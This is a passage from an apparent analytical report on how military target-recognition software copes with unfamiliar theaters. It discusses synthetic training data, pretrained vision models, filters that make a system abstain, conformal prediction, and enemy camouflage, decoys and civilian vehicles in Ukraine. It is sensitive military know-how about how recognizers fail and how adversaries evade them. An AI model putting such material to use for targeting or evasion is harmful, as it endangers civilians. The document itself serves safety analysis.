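Eight real photographs of each type beat 150 rendered ones by 36 points. Adding rendered images to the real photographs still helped, by about 15 points with eight photographs of each type and 5 with 24. Generated images added less, probably because the generator tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, whatever viewpoint the prompt specified. For the last row, the researchers made the generator follow the outline of a 3D model, which helped most when they had few real photographs.

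The generator learned from the same 8 or 24 photographs as the detector, so it had little additional information about the vehicles. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison that supports the same explanation. Classifiers trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion did consistently worse than classifiers trained on suitable real pictures from Stable Diffusion's own training data.

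The table leaves out another ten photographs of each type, which the researchers used to choose the best version of every detector, including the one trained only on rendered images. The test photographs came from the same web search as the training photographs and mostly showed vehicles close up, so the experiment measures how to cope with a shortage of images but not with a new theater. All 15 types were military, so the experiment also didn't test whether the detector would mistake a bus for a howitzer.

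Researchers don't yet know why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images stop the network from relying on artifacts the simulator leaves in its images. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple shapes into objects. A few real images might be enough to correct those layers, whereas relearning the simple shapes would take many more.

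Some ways of combining synthetic and real data fail. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) tried two natural methods of transferring what a network had learned from synthetic radar images to a small set of real ones. Neither worked, and they proposed a different method. Gains with photographs therefore do not guarantee gains with radar, and developers need to test the combination on the sensor they will use.

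### Simulation as a test

Simulation also lets testers change one condition at a time. They can render the same launcher at the same distance with and without snow, and attribute any change in the score to the snow. They can also create situations that are too rare or dangerous to photograph, such as an ambulance half hidden by smoke.

To imitate a whole theater, testers need realistic combinations of conditions. *A graphical user interface for multi-modal operating condition sampling* (2023) describes software that draws them from a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram in which each condition has probabilities that depend on others. Suppose snow covers the ground on 80 percent of days, and crews use white netting on 60 percent of launchers when there is snow but only 5 percent when there isn't. The model then produces

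P(snow, white netting) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48,
P(no snow, white netting) = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

If testers sampled netting color and ground cover independently, keeping the same overall proportions, white netting on bare ground would make up almost 10 percent of the test instead of 1 percent. The score would then give too much weight to a combination the force will hardly ever meet.

The probabilities are still guesses about the theater. *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, by Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024), examines how the sampling strategy affects an evaluation when the sensor's viewing angles differ. As with real samples, rare conditions that endanger civilians need extra test images.

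In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used the drone simulator AirSim to photograph a virtual city from above. They trained six detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction, each on its own set of 1,000 images. One set had clear weather, and the others had mostly rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves.

The detector trained in clear weather had an F1 score of 0.68 out of 1 on new clear-weather images, but it scored 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three test sets that mixed several kinds of bad weather. The other five detectors, which were trained on bad-weather images, scored between 0.55 and 0.57 on the first of those sets, 0.31 or 0.32 on the second, and between 0.48 and 0.57 on the third. The one trained on falling leaves did as well as the one trained on snow. A likely reason is that each bad-weather collection also contained low levels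 of the other effects, so those five detectors had trained on some of every effect, while the clear-weather detector had trained on none.

This suggests that a force with only desert images may benefit from adding a mixture of mild weather effects to them, even if nobody can predict the exact weather. But the second test set was hard for every detector, and simulated snow differs from real snow. The study also did not test whether the detectors could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

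Ngu and colleagues also tried rules that discard detections likely to be wrong, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle in overlapping boxes. With these rules, 62 percent of the clear-weather detector's labels on the first test set were correct, up from 35 percent, while the share of objects it found fell only from 27 to 25 percent. Because the rules only discard detections, they could not recover the roughly three quarters of objects that the detector had missed.

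A bad model can pass a test that uses images from the same simulator as its training images. If the simulator always draws launchers with the same regular echo, a model that relies on that echo will also find it in every test image of a launcher. If nobody built a 3D model of the local tractor and trailer, the test can't show that the software mistakes them for a launcher. New random images from the same simulator don't help, because they have the same faults.

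In a 2026 study by Camus and colleagues, networks trained on many surfaces averaged 93.6 percent accuracy on simulated test images but no more than 87 percent on real ones, so the real error rate was about twice the simulated one. The simulated test was well designed, with new ground surfaces and different angles, and the researchers had even distorted the images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality.

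The simulated test was still useful for comparisons. Networks trained on one kind of ground lost 3.7 points on average when tested on another, which correctly indicated that variety in the ground matters. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe other evidence that simulated tests can reproduce many of the trends in real ones. Testers can therefore use simulation to find weaknesses and compare models, but they need real images to estimate an error rate. A test in a second simulator could reveal artifacts specific to the first, but not omissions that the two share.

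Researchers at Purdue University and Virginia Tech are trying to measure how well simulated detection results carry over to real drones. They use a Bayesian network to relate results in simulation to results on a surrogate drone and on the drone in actual service (Systems Engineering Research Center [SERC], 2025). How reliable this is depends on the real flight data, and a relationship measured over Indiana may not hold over a snowy forest.

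Policy researchers have been cautious about these methods. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) primer *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes their use in international security as mostly experimental and exploratory, but notes the benefit of highly diverse training data. UNIDIR's account of a later seminar calls synthetic data "no panacea" and warns that it can worsen the data problems it is supposed to solve. The radar results support both the interest in synthetic data and the warning about it. A buyer can therefore ask the supplier for separate scores on simulated and real images, and for the share of each class that was synthetic.

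### Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

A pretrained vision model learns general visual features from a very large collection of pictures before anyone trains it for a particular task. DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million images without labels. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. An open-vocabulary detector uses such a model to look for whatever the user describes. It turns the description into a list of numbers t and each candidate box into a list v of the same length, and compares them, typically with

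similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|).

The box gets the label whose description is most similar to its contents. To add a class, the user writes another description or supplies a few example pictures, without retraining the network.

Broad training data should make a general-purpose vision model less dependent on one desert or one season. The TNO experiments used a detector built on DINOv2, which probably helps explain why 24 photographs of each type were enough for it to score 83.1. That score may be slightly too high, since DINOv2 learned from web images and the test photographs also came from the web. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a detector design that held up well on unfamiliar images after pretraining on a very large collection, but did substantially worse with less data. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than the design alone.

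Adding new classes to a recognizer quickly would be valuable in war. Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024) write in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* that retraining an ordinary recognizer for a new class can take days or weeks. Their system, developed at the Draper laboratory in the United States, accepts new classes just before use. In one photograph, it picked out two medical trucks among nearly identical ordinary trucks. A force could use this ability to mark protected vehicles as well as targets, although a single photograph doesn't show how reliable it is.

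Palladino and colleagues tested the system more thoroughly on unexploded munitions. Drones flew eight to ten meters above a runway and photographed 410 items of six kinds in 21 layouts. The model had not been trained on any of them. Its F1 score was 0.69, averaged over the six kinds with more weight for the common ones. Everything it labeled as a 155-millimeter artillery shell was one, but it correctly labeled only 28 percent of the shells. Only 42 percent of its labels for one type of bomblet were right.

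The researchers explain that the shells have few features that can be described in words. "Shaped like a bullet" and "olive" also fit other munitions. Vehicles would present the same problem, because "a long truck carrying tubes" describes both a rocket launcher and a truck loaded with pipes. The result is impressive for a model with no training on these objects, but the runway was otherwise empty, and a road full of civilian traffic would contain many more objects that the model could mistake for targets.

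The main argument against relying on general-purpose vision models is that they are trained mostly on ordinary color photographs taken from the ground, while military software often works with overhead, infrared or radar images. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the models may match thermal images to words poorly. In satellite tests by Al-Emadi and colleagues, the two detectors trained on both pictures and text usually lost less accuracy than the others, but they still lost more than half their score going from one country's floods to another's.

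Developers can pretrain a model on images from the kind of sensor it will be used with. *Knowledge Without Learning* (Garza, Hellstern and colleagues, 2025), from Lockheed Martin and Bedrock Research, compared the general-purpose model DINOv2 with one model adapted to overhead photographs and another adapted further to radar. The radar model was trained on 132,508 pieces of satellite radar images. The researchers then gave it about 1,000 images of ships and 70 hand-picked images of military ships, and checked which images it treated as similar. It separated most of the military ships from the rest, but placed some among ordinary ones.

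This shows that the radar model's features contain useful information, but the researchers measured how well the images formed groups, not how often the model identified a ship correctly. A person still had to say which group was military. At least some of the military ships came from the port of Hong Kong, so the surroundings may have helped set them apart. The radar model grouped ships more consistently, but the models trained on ordinary and overhead photographs did better on measures based on how densely the groups were packed.

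Shaya's test of SARATR-X showed that pretraining on radar images does not prevent a large loss of performance in unfamiliar scenes. Pretraining also cannot help with concept shift, such as when fighters use civilian pickups.

Very large training collections also make it harder to compare the new theater with the training data. A force can list the months and locations of a few thousand drone images, but hardly anyone can say how many of 142 million web pictures show a snow-covered tractor from above. This makes it harder for the force to predict where the model will fail, so it depends more on labeled images from the theater itself.

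## Making the system recognize unfamiliar scenes and hold back

No matter how many images a force collects or simulates, its recognizer will eventually process something that appears in none of them, such as a local make of tractor or a village after an ice storm. An ordinary classifier assigns it one of the labels it learned in training. Out-of-distribution detection adds a filter that scores how closely each input resembles the training data. If the score is too low, the system abstains, withholding its label and either leaving the case to a person or taking no action.

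### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

The simplest filter reuses the classifier's own confidence. If z_i is the number the network computes for class i, the probability of that class and the filter's score are

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),  S(x) = max_i p_i.

Researchers call S(x) the maximum softmax probability. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses a version of it to decide when a radar recognizer should withhold its label.

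This score depends only on the differences between the numbers. Suppose a network that knows only launchers and tractors computes 10 and 5 for one image, and 3 and −2 for another. Its confidence is 99.3 percent both times, although the lower numbers may mean that the second image resembles neither class. The energy score keeps that information by using the sum at the bottom of the fraction:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

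The energy is about −10 for the first image and −3 for the second. The filter rejects images whose energy is too high.

Another method measures distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers used earlier to compare two theaters. If f(x) is the embedding of the new image and f_k that of the kth closest training image, the score is

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f_k‖,

and a large distance leads to rejection. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, count only training images of the class that the classifier has chosen. A civilian truck may lie close to the training images of army trucks but far from the launchers whose name it received. As noted earlier, though, a network may give a tractor and a launcher nearly the same embedding.

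Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. With M networks, a common measure of disagreement is

I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),  H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

where p_m holds the probabilities from network m and p̄ is their average. H, the entropy, is largest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. If one network gives "launcher" 95 percent and another gives "tractor" 95 percent, I is about 0.5. If both give "launcher" 95 percent, it is zero. Networks trained on the same desert images can easily agree on the same wrong answer, however. Hodge and colleagues, whose 2025 review covers these methods from the standpoint of safety assurance, consider ensembles of this kind good enough for testing and lower-risk systems but not for most safety-critical operation.

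Comparisons of the methods differ on which is best. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić, 2023) found a convincing advantage for nearest-neighbor distance over softmax confidence. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of methods on satellite, aerial and infrared images and found that plain softmax confidence beat most of the methods that require extra training. A force therefore has to compare several methods on images from its own sensor.

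### Fewer errors in exchange for fewer answers

A classifier that may decline to answer performs what statisticians call selective prediction. Two numbers describe it:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs,
selective error = wrong answers / inputs answered.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error too. The table shows an invented case with 1,000 detections, 200 of them of types missing from the training data. The filter keeps 95 percent of familiar objects and rejects 70 percent of unfamiliar ones. The third row uses a stricter threshold, and the last row uses the original filter in a theater where half of the detections are unfamiliar.

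| Filter and traffic | Familiar kept | Unfamiliar let through | Total rejected | Unfamiliar share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 200 unfamiliar | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Keeps 95%, catches 70% | 760 | 60 | 180 | 7.3% |
| Keeps 80%, catches 90% | 640 | 20 | 340 | 3.0% |
| Keeps 95%, catches 70%, 500 unfamiliar | 475 | 150 | 375 | 24% |

The original filter rejects 40 familiar objects and 140 unfamiliar ones, so coverage is 82 percent. The classifier mislabels all 60 unfamiliar objects that get through. If 40 of them are civilian vehicles and half of those get a military label, 20 civilian vehicles become candidates for attack. The classifier also still makes its ordinary mistakes on the 760 familiar objects that get through.

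The stricter threshold stops 40 more unfamiliar objects, but also 120 more familiar ones. In the last row, the filter performs as well as before, but almost a quarter of the objects it passes are unfamiliar. The same filter therefore protects less in a more foreign theater, even if its two percentages don't get worse there.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of plausible labels and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Developers take n labeled images that played no part in training and compute, for each one,

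s = 1 − p_y,

where p_y is the probability the network gave to the correct label. They choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the values, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q. For a new image, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 999 images and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of 0.3 or more.

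The set then contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its value of s is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted order, so it falls within the first 900 nine times out of ten. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets.

A weapon or decision aid could abstain unless the set contains exactly one label. But the guarantee is an average over all images, so the error rate can be higher on the images where the system acts. Suppose 80 of 100 sets contain several labels and all 80 include the right one. Then 10 of the 20 single-label sets can be wrong and the method still meets its 90 percent guarantee.

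Distribution shift removes the assumption on which the guarantee rests. If a network gives a snow-covered tractor 0.95 for "launcher" and 0.02 for "tractor", the set contains only "launcher" and the system does not abstain. Such cases may have been rare in the desert and common in the new theater. In general,

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any one event has in the two theaters. If TV is 0.5, the guarantee falls from 90 to 40 percent. Calculating TV requires labeled images from the new theater. With enough of those, developers can compute a new q and restore the guarantee, for as long as conditions stay as they were when the images were taken. No choice of q helps with a vehicle whose class is missing from the list of labels.

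### Easy cases and hard ones

Researchers usually summarize a filter's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect filter scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50 percent. Another measure is the false-positive rate at 95 percent acceptance, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when testers set the threshold to let through 95 percent of familiar ones. For the filter in the example, that share is 30 percent.

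The second measure is more useful to a commander because it describes an actual setting of the filter, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also warns that the AUROC can mislead when the two groups differ in size. In the example, the original filter has the same AUROC in both theaters, but the unfamiliar share of what it passes rises from 7 to 24 percent.

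Both measures depend heavily on what the testers count as unfamiliar. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates "near" inputs, which belong to new classes but look similar to the training images, from "far" inputs, which also look obviously different. A civilian truck built on the same chassis as an army truck is a near case, while a harbor full of ships is a far case for software trained only on images of desert roads.

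Inkawhich tested this range with radar images. The classifier learned seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicle types from 25 labeled images of each, and the other three types served as hard unfamiliar cases. It also trained on about 100,000 other radar images, mostly of ships, for which the correct output was equal probability for all seven classes. This technique, called outlier exposure, trains the network to output low confidence.

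*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) pairs an infrared image classifier with a second network that estimates whether an object belongs to a known class. The data came from a US Army image collection of military and civilian vehicles.

| Sensor and familiar types | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, seven military types | Random noise | 99.5% |
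| Radar, seven military types | Simulated vehicles on roads | 97.3% |
| Radar, seven military types | Simulated vehicles on grass | 87.2% |
| Radar, seven military types | Three other military types | 84.0% |
| Infrared, six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 87% |
| Infrared, five tracked types | Six wheeled types, including a pickup and an SUV | 79% |

In the last row, the filter rated a randomly chosen wheeled vehicle as more familiar than a randomly chosen tracked one about one time in five. Three older methods did worse, scoring between 53 and 67 percent. The wheeled group mixes armored vehicles with the pickup and the SUV, so the result doesn't show how often the filter would reject the civilian ones.

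Without outlier exposure, Inkawhich's classifier did worst on random noise, which should have been the easiest case. Its AUROC for noise was 21.3 percent, meaning it usually rated noise as more familiar than the vehicles it had trained on. Performance on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) draws the same conclusion from a network trained on five MSTAR types and tested on all ten.

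The most serious errors occur when the classifier labels an unfamiliar object with high confidence, and an average over all unfamiliar inputs can hide them. Chen and colleagues measured these errors separately, using ordinary photographs of aircraft. They trained a network on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. Of the unknown aircraft that the network labeled with at least 90 percent confidence, a softmax filter accepted 87 percent and an energy filter accepted 98 percent.

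Their own method, which combines the distance to the chosen class with other checks, accepted only 7 percent of these aircraft, but it also rejected 70 percent of the aircraft the network knew. At that rejection rate, it let through fewer confident mistakes than any other method they tested. This is a real improvement, but few units would keep using software that rejected so many familiar targets. The trade-off was better on a large set of images of everyday objects, where the method rejected 24 percent of familiar images and accepted 34 percent of the unfamiliar ones that the network classified confidently. The softmax filter rejected 26 percent and accepted 76 percent.

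A better classifier does not reliably solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older network with DINOv2, the share of familiar aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10 to 50 percent, but the share of confident unknowns that passed the softmax filter also rose, from 48 to 87 percent. When the infrared researchers switched to a larger network, it classified slightly better but rejected unfamiliar vehicles less well. They cite earlier work that found the opposite, a strong correlation between the two abilities. A supplier's accuracy score therefore can't replace a test of the filter.

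Giving the filter the names of unfamiliar classes may help with near cases. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision-language model that detected near cases with over 90 percent accuracy when researchers gave it those names. A force could supply names such as "farm tractor" and "logging truck", but this works only for objects the force has thought of, and such models are still weak with thermal images. The review lists the gap between near and far cases as an open problem.

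### When familiar targets look unfamiliar

A filter can also reject targets the force trained it to recognize. Inkawhich's network learned from images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees. At 30 degrees, it scored known vehicles much as it had scored unknown vehicles at 17 degrees. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown vehicles would also reject most of the known ones, and a looser threshold would accept many of both.

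Xiang and colleagues found the same difficulty in overhead images. They trained on 94 classes of satellite photograph and tested on images from other sources. Average filter performance fell by about 20 to 30 percent when the angle, height or resolution changed, and by about 30 to 40 percent when the kind of sensor changed. The filters often rejected familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

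An infrared image of a known tank in snow and a sharp image of an unknown tractor may get the same score but call for different responses. Another sensor or a lower pass might be enough to identify the tank, while identifying the tractor requires someone who knows local tractors.

One way to separate them is to monitor the quality of the image itself. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, attached a small extra network to an object detector. They trained it to give similar embeddings to images with the same damage, such as blur or noise, whatever the images showed. The warning score is

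S_deg(x) = 1 − z(x) · μ,

where z(x) is the new image's embedding, μ is a reference embedding from clean images, and both have length one. Developers choose the threshold from clean images, according to how many false warnings they can accept.

On ordinary photographs with artificial damage, the monitor's AUROC rose from 89 percent for the mildest damage to 97 percent for the most severe, while the best measure based on the detector's confidence rose from 53 to 78 percent. Without retraining, the monitor also scored between 84 and 99 percent on two collections of drone images. Real weather was harder, with scores from about 64 to 97 percent for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog. Training with simulated weather improved these scores.

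This kind of monitor can warn the operator when fog hides a group of people. The other filters can't, because they score only objects that the software has detected. With a warning about the whole image, the operator knows that a result of "nothing found" may be worthless. The monitor does not detect new types of object, though, so a clear picture of an unfamiliar tractor would not trigger a warning. A change of camera may also require a new warning threshold.

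A system can detect unfamiliar viewing angles without a learned monitor, because the aircraft already records the angle. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each radar image with the nearest angle in the training data for each candidate class, and deferring to an analyst when the gap is large. In Shaya's tests, a vehicle type with no training images near the test angle was mislabeled as a better-covered type 26 percent of the time at a gap of 15 degrees and 69 percent at 30. The rule would catch many of these errors before anyone saw a confident label. It can't help with a type that has no training images at any angle, because that type is never a candidate.

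### What happens after the system abstains

Abstention protects civilians only if the system's next step is safe. American policy, in Directive 3000.09, already requires weapons to end an engagement, or get further input from an operator, if they can't complete it within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon can comply in an unfamiliar scene only if something on board detects that the scene is outside those limits.

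The most cautious response is not to attack. This requires no radio link or free operator, so it is the natural default when an enemy jams communications. But a munition already in flight must come down somewhere, so planners have to choose where it will land or how to disarm it. In air defense, holding fire can also lead to deaths. A Patriot battery that held fire on every unusual object would not have shot down the British Tornado, but it might have let a real missile through.

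A reusable drone can instead return to base, or fly to where its link works again and send the images from there. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, the drone may be unable to find its way. A one-way munition lacks this option. Returning also doesn't relieve overloaded operators, because someone must still examine the unclear images, and the target may have moved by then.

Referring an unfamiliar scene to a person makes the best use of human knowledge, because an analyst can ask for another sensor or recognize a local bus. But jamming can cut off the analyst's reply, so designers must decide what the weapon does when none arrives. It should treat a timeout as a refusal, because if it treats a missing reply as consent, jamming will allow it to fire without human approval.

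Referral weakens more gradually when analysts are overloaded. If the filter in the example refers 180 detections an hour to one analyst, each gets 20 seconds, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent on some of Lavender's names. Giving each one two minutes would take six analysts. The filter also refers the strangest and least clear detections, which probably take longer than average to review. When the queue is full, the system should default to no attack on the remaining cases rather than act on the classifier's best guess.

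In a decision aid, abstention can create a different danger if the software removes the boxes it is unsure about. An unfamiliar bus beside a real target then disappears from the screen, and the commander may approve a strike on what looks like an isolated vehicle. The software should keep the box and mark it "unknown", and anyone estimating civilian harm should count the object as possibly occupied by civilians.

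Hodge and colleagues argue that designers need to plan for these responses from the start because they affect the whole system, not just the recognizer. The review recommends measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated acceptance rate, rather than a request for a "robust" filter. It also cautions against treating a good score as proof of safety, since a filter that works 99 percent of the time can still allow serious harm in the other 1 percent.

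### Pressure on the filter in wartime

Commanders may loosen a filter that rejects too much. Suppose a new viewing angle cuts the share of familiar objects that the example's filter keeps from 95 to 60 percent. The filter now rejects 460 of 1,000 detections, including 320 familiar objects. A unit under fire will see real launchers among the rejected detections and have an obvious reason to lower the threshold. If that restores the share of familiar objects kept to 95 percent but reduces the share of unfamiliar objects caught to 20 percent, 160 unfamiliar objects get through instead of 60. Users of the infrared system can adjust its threshold, so nothing technical prevents this.

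A force can require a senior officer's approval for any change to the threshold, keep a record of each change, and show the expected number of extra errors beside the control. Locking the threshold would stop hasty changes, but units might then switch the software off or act on unfiltered detections. Training on images from the new angle is better where time allows, because familiar targets then score as familiar again and the unit has less reason to loosen the threshold.

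Enemies can also provoke abstention by using smoke or odd paint to make a launcher look unfamiliar, so that the weapon holds fire and the launcher survives. They could also flood analysts with strange objects as decoys. Critics can fairly object that predictable abstention gives the enemy an easy defense. However, abstention mainly hinders the attacker's mission, while a confident guess endangers whoever is in the vehicle. The force can still identify the launcher by other means and attack it lawfully. This reply is weakest when the launcher is about to fire on a city, because holding fire then endangers civilians too.

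The hardest objection to answer is that the filter comes from the same old data as the classifier. Its embeddings, thresholds and examples of "unfamiliar" all predate the new theater. Hodge and colleagues note that detectors trained on known examples of unfamiliar data can do poorly on new ones. Developers can reduce this dependence by using images from the theater itself. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) combines the original satellite images with images from an unknown source, and uses the trained model's features to generate stand-in labels for "familiar" and "unfamiliar". A force could apply the idea to unlabeled images from its first drone flights, but those images will contain few examples of rare vehicles, and the stand-in labels can be wrong.

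Images from the new theater don't help with concept shift either. A pickup that fighters have taken over looks as familiar as before, so the filter passes it.

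## Planning for an enemy that changes its equipment and tactics

Fighters may switch to civilian pickups because drones kept destroying their army trucks. An enemy can see which of its vehicles get hit, and it changes how the next ones look. A model can therefore become outdated even in the theater its training data came from, with the same terrain, season and sensor.

Part of this decline happens even if the enemy changes nothing. Suppose an army has 60 launchers in the open and 40 under nets, and the software finds 90 percent of the open ones and 30 percent of the netted ones. It finds 66 of the 100. If the attacker destroys all 66, only 6 open launchers and 28 netted ones remain, and at the same rates the software finds about 14 of those 34. Its success rate drops from 66 to 41 percent because most of the remaining launchers are under nets, and the surviving crews will also notice that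 nets make launchers harder to find.

### What the enemy changes

Camouflage causes covariate shift because it changes how a vehicle looks but not what type it is. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at TNO in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multispectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but largely preserves its outline. The researchers could test multispectral camouflage on only four vehicle types. The photographs were close-ups in which the vehicles were generally easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar military types apart. It might miss the vehicles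 altogether in images taken from a high-flying drone.

Improvised armor also causes covariate shift, although crews add it to survive explosions rather than to confuse software. Ukrainian sources reported cages over Russian tank turrets in August 2021, before the full-scale invasion. By 2023, some Russian trucks had walls of logs as armor. In April 2024, tanks appeared under steel sheds that covered almost everything but the gun, and observers called these vehicles turtle tanks.

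Other changes seem aimed at the software. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* reports that old tires appeared on the wings of Russian bombers around August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported black and white stripes on Russian supply trucks, which Ukrainian drones were attacking up to 200 kilometers behind the front. A second pattern, with swirls, appeared soon after. Nobody has published measurements of how well the paint works.

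A new launcher variant is an extreme case of label shift because its class was absent from training. Captured equipment causes concept shift. In the spring of 2025, observers saw a Russian unit operating an American-made Bradley fighting vehicle captured from Ukrainian forces, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025). Software that treats every Bradley as friendly would overlook that vehicle, but retraining it to treat Bradleys as hostile would endanger Ukrainian crews.

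Decoys are concept shift too, because an image that would once have shown a launcher may now show painted wood. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), William Biggerstaff of the US Naval War College describes wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, that were hard to distinguish from real ones in Russian drone images. Russian ships fired cruise missiles at them, and Russia claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent. Decoys also hinder Maven, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). A strike on a decoy wastes a missile and endangers anyone living nearby.

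The changes most dangerous to civilians are those that make fighters look more like them. Russian forces attacked near Bahatyr, in the Donetsk region, with 18 motorcycles and 10 civilian vehicles fitted with protection against drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia starts using civilian cars with extensive anti-drone protection*. Militarnyi's *Edelweiss Brigade Repels Russian Car-Borne Assault in Siverskyi Sector* describes another assault in cars and reports that Russian forces have used Soviet off-road vehicles from the 1950s to 1970s since at least 2023. In June 2025 Ukraine also used ordinary vehicles, launching drones at Russian bombers from trucks inside Russia, an operation that the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* examines.

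Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025—and gained 30% more ground* (2026) reports that Russian forces mostly stopped using armored vehicles in 2025 and advanced on foot. They still had vehicles, but drones spotted those easily, while infantry could slip past. For a recognizer this is label shift, with fewer tanks and more people. It also raises the risk of wrongful targeting, because soldiers are much harder to tell from villagers than tanks are from tractors. If soldiers put on civilian clothes, concept shift follows, and the image may contain nothing that distinguishes them from civilians.

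### How quickly models lose value in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets". He said this is because the targets are still camouflaged, and that the technology works better in large offensives, where they are not. The figure is his own estimate, and he did not say how many targets it was based on. "Capture" could mean detecting a vehicle or locking a drone onto it.

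Other figures sound better, but they also come from people with a stake in the software. Ukraine's defense ministry said in 2025 that its Avengers system could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In the demonstration he gave for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the percentages appeared above individual vehicles and fell as the vehicles got farther away, so they seem to be confidence scores. The Air Force's 2021 test showed that a high confidence score doesn't mean high accuracy.

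An anonymous officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. His account fits Matviyuk's, but neither man separated camouflage from other causes, such as poor cameras or targets only a few pixels wide.

There is even less evidence on how long a model stays useful. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that any one paint scheme would have a "brief shelf life". Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern. The retrained model might be useful for less time than it took to build. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*,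 a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently because of decoys and camouflage, but it gives no interval. Some developers favor small models trained on small datasets, partly because they are quick to update.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes the pace of battlefield technology as a whole, which is only a rough guide to how long a recognizer stays accurate. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defense companies, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that Ukraine's advantage lies in constantly updating its data. She may well be right, but companies that sell updates benefit when buyers believe that old models expire quickly. Nobody has published a curve of accuracy against a model's age, which would show how quickly at least one system becomes outdated.

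### How retraining can turn missed attacks into wrongful ones

An outdated model misses a launcher that the enemy has hidden under a net. The attacker loses an opportunity, and the launcher may later be used to kill people, but the miss does not put anyone new at risk of a mistaken strike. The model also misses enemy forces that have switched to civilian vehicles. The danger to civilians comes when developers retrain the model to detect those vehicles, because it may then flag similar ones that civilians are driving.

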